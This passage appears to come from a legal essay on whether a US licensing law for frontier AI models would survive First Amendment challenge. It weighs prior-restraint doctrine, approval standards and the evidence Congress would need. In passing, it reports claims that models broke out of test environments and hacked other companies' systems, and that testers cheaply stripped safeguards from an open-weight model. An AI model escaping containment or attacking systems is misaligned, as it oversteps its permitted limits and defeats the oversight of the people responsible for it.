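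A license for frontier models could qualify for the looser rule if officials could refuse it only because the weights were badly protected or the model had attacked other computers during a test. If they could also refuse it because the model's answers were too informative or persuasive, a court would probably require the safeguards from *Freedman*. Congress could reduce the risk by allowing refusals only on neutral grounds and enforcing any rules about answers separately, after release.

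The standard for approval would also have to be clear. Under the July FRONTIER bill, evaluators would ask whether a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test may be sensible for an audit, but it would be dangerous for a license, because an official would have to judge how much a model's answers are worth to the public. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about videos of animal cruelty, the Supreme Court called it "startling and dangerous" to decide whether speech deserves protection by weighing its value against its social costs.

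Clear standards would also make retaliation harder. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how officials might use broad powers against a company they have publicly attacked. If officials can refuse a license because a model seems too dangerous, they can delay a critic's product for months without mentioning the criticism.

Deadlines for reviewing models involve a trade-off between safety and free speech. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release but would not let it block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute warned that such a requirement would have force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. But a license with a short deadline would be easier to defend under *Freedman*, because the government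 could not silence the developer merely by delaying.

The July bill's emergency orders would have trouble meeting *Freedman*'s requirements if the Secretary used them against a model's answers. A provisional order could last 45 days before ordinary court review became available, and the developer would then have to sue. The bill preserved claims that the emergency power itself was unconstitutional, but it was less clear whether a developer could immediately argue that a particular order violated its right to speak.

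"Imminent catastrophic risk" is also broader than it sounds. The bill defined it as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, the definition covers a present risk of a disaster that may be far off. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, which the government lost, Justice William Brennan, writing only for himself, would have allowed a prior restraint only on proof that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause something like the loss of a troop ship at sea.

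The government had more success in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the order was valid. The case suggests that a judge might block a model that gave detailed help with nuclear weapons, but that the order would achieve little once the same information was available elsewhere.

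### What Congress would have to show

To justify the neutral duties, Congress would need substantial evidence from which it could reasonably infer a serious danger. Government tests of hacking ability, like those CAISI has run on American and Chinese models, could provide some of that evidence.

A developer could fairly say that a score on hacking challenges doesn't show what its chatbot would do for an ordinary customer with the safeguards on. That argument is weaker against a rule requiring developers to secure model weights, because a state that steals the weights can remove the safeguards itself, as testers cheaply did with Zhipu's open-weight model. Hacking tests are therefore stronger evidence for a duty to protect weights than for a ban on release. They are not evidence about persuasion or about biological and chemical weapons.

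Congress could also use evidence from real incidents. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to amend the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Jacobs has said that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". For such incidents to be useful in court, Congress should establish what each model did, who had instructed it and which precautions failed. A committee could learn this from hearings and company records.

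Statements of concern would add less. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and asked for binding standards and independent evaluations. The letter shows that many organizations are worried, but a court would want the evidence behind their concern. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement on pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Their views deserve more weight because they know the technology and regulation would burden some of them. But they asked the government to support work on tools for slowing AI development, which is different from endorsing a mandatory limit.

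A long list of concerns could hurt the government in court. The 2025 bill, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), cites risks to national security, public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and labor markets. If Congress attached the same list to every duty, a court would find it harder to tell whether one content-neutral reason would have been enough on its own. Separate findings for theft, autonomous attacks and weapons instructions would be more useful.

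Congress should also explain why milder measures would fail. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House has also set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside auditors. A developer challenging a mandatory license would argue that Congress never waited to see whether these measures worked. ARI and its cosigners reply that companies decide how far voluntary commitments go. Records of a company withholding a model from review or ignoring an auditor's warning would greatly strengthen that reply.

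The weapons duty would need stronger evidence because the government would have to prove its case under strict scrutiny. The government could measure whether a model helps people complete the difficult steps in making a weapon by comparing people who have access to the model with people who have only the internet.

### The objection that these companies are American

An American developer's most obvious argument against relying on *TikTok* is that China does not control the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies with First Amendment rights. Courts would also have less reason to give federal officials the special deference they show them on foreign affairs.

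The government can reply that *Turner* and *Ward*, which concerned cable television and concert noise, involved no foreign adversary either. It could rely on both cases to defend a neutral law about autonomous attacks without mentioning China.

This reply is correct, but *Turner* also shows how much work it requires. After the Supreme Court sent the case back, the parties spent another 18 months gathering evidence and produced tens of thousands of pages. The burden on cable companies was also modest, since about 94.5 percent of cable systems did not have to drop any programming. Blocking the release of a model would burden its developer and users much more, and a court would expect the evidence to justify that burden.

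Congress would also have to choose carefully which companies to cover. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on paper and ink that fell on only a few large newspapers, partly because a government can use such a tax to punish particular publishers. In *Turner I*, it distinguished the cable rules because they applied to almost every cable system in the country. The July FRONTIER bill reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which would probably cover only a few companies. Congress could defend those thresholds by showing that the largest developers build the most dangerous models, but a threshold based on what a model can do would fit that reason better than one based on revenue.

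The objection is weakest against weight-security requirements. The expected thief is a foreign adversary, though not one that owns the developer, and the government can explain what that adversary wants and how it has stolen information before. Congress could therefore ask courts to defer to its predictions under *Turner* and to respect the executive's judgment about a foreign threat. The Court relied on that combination in *TikTok*.
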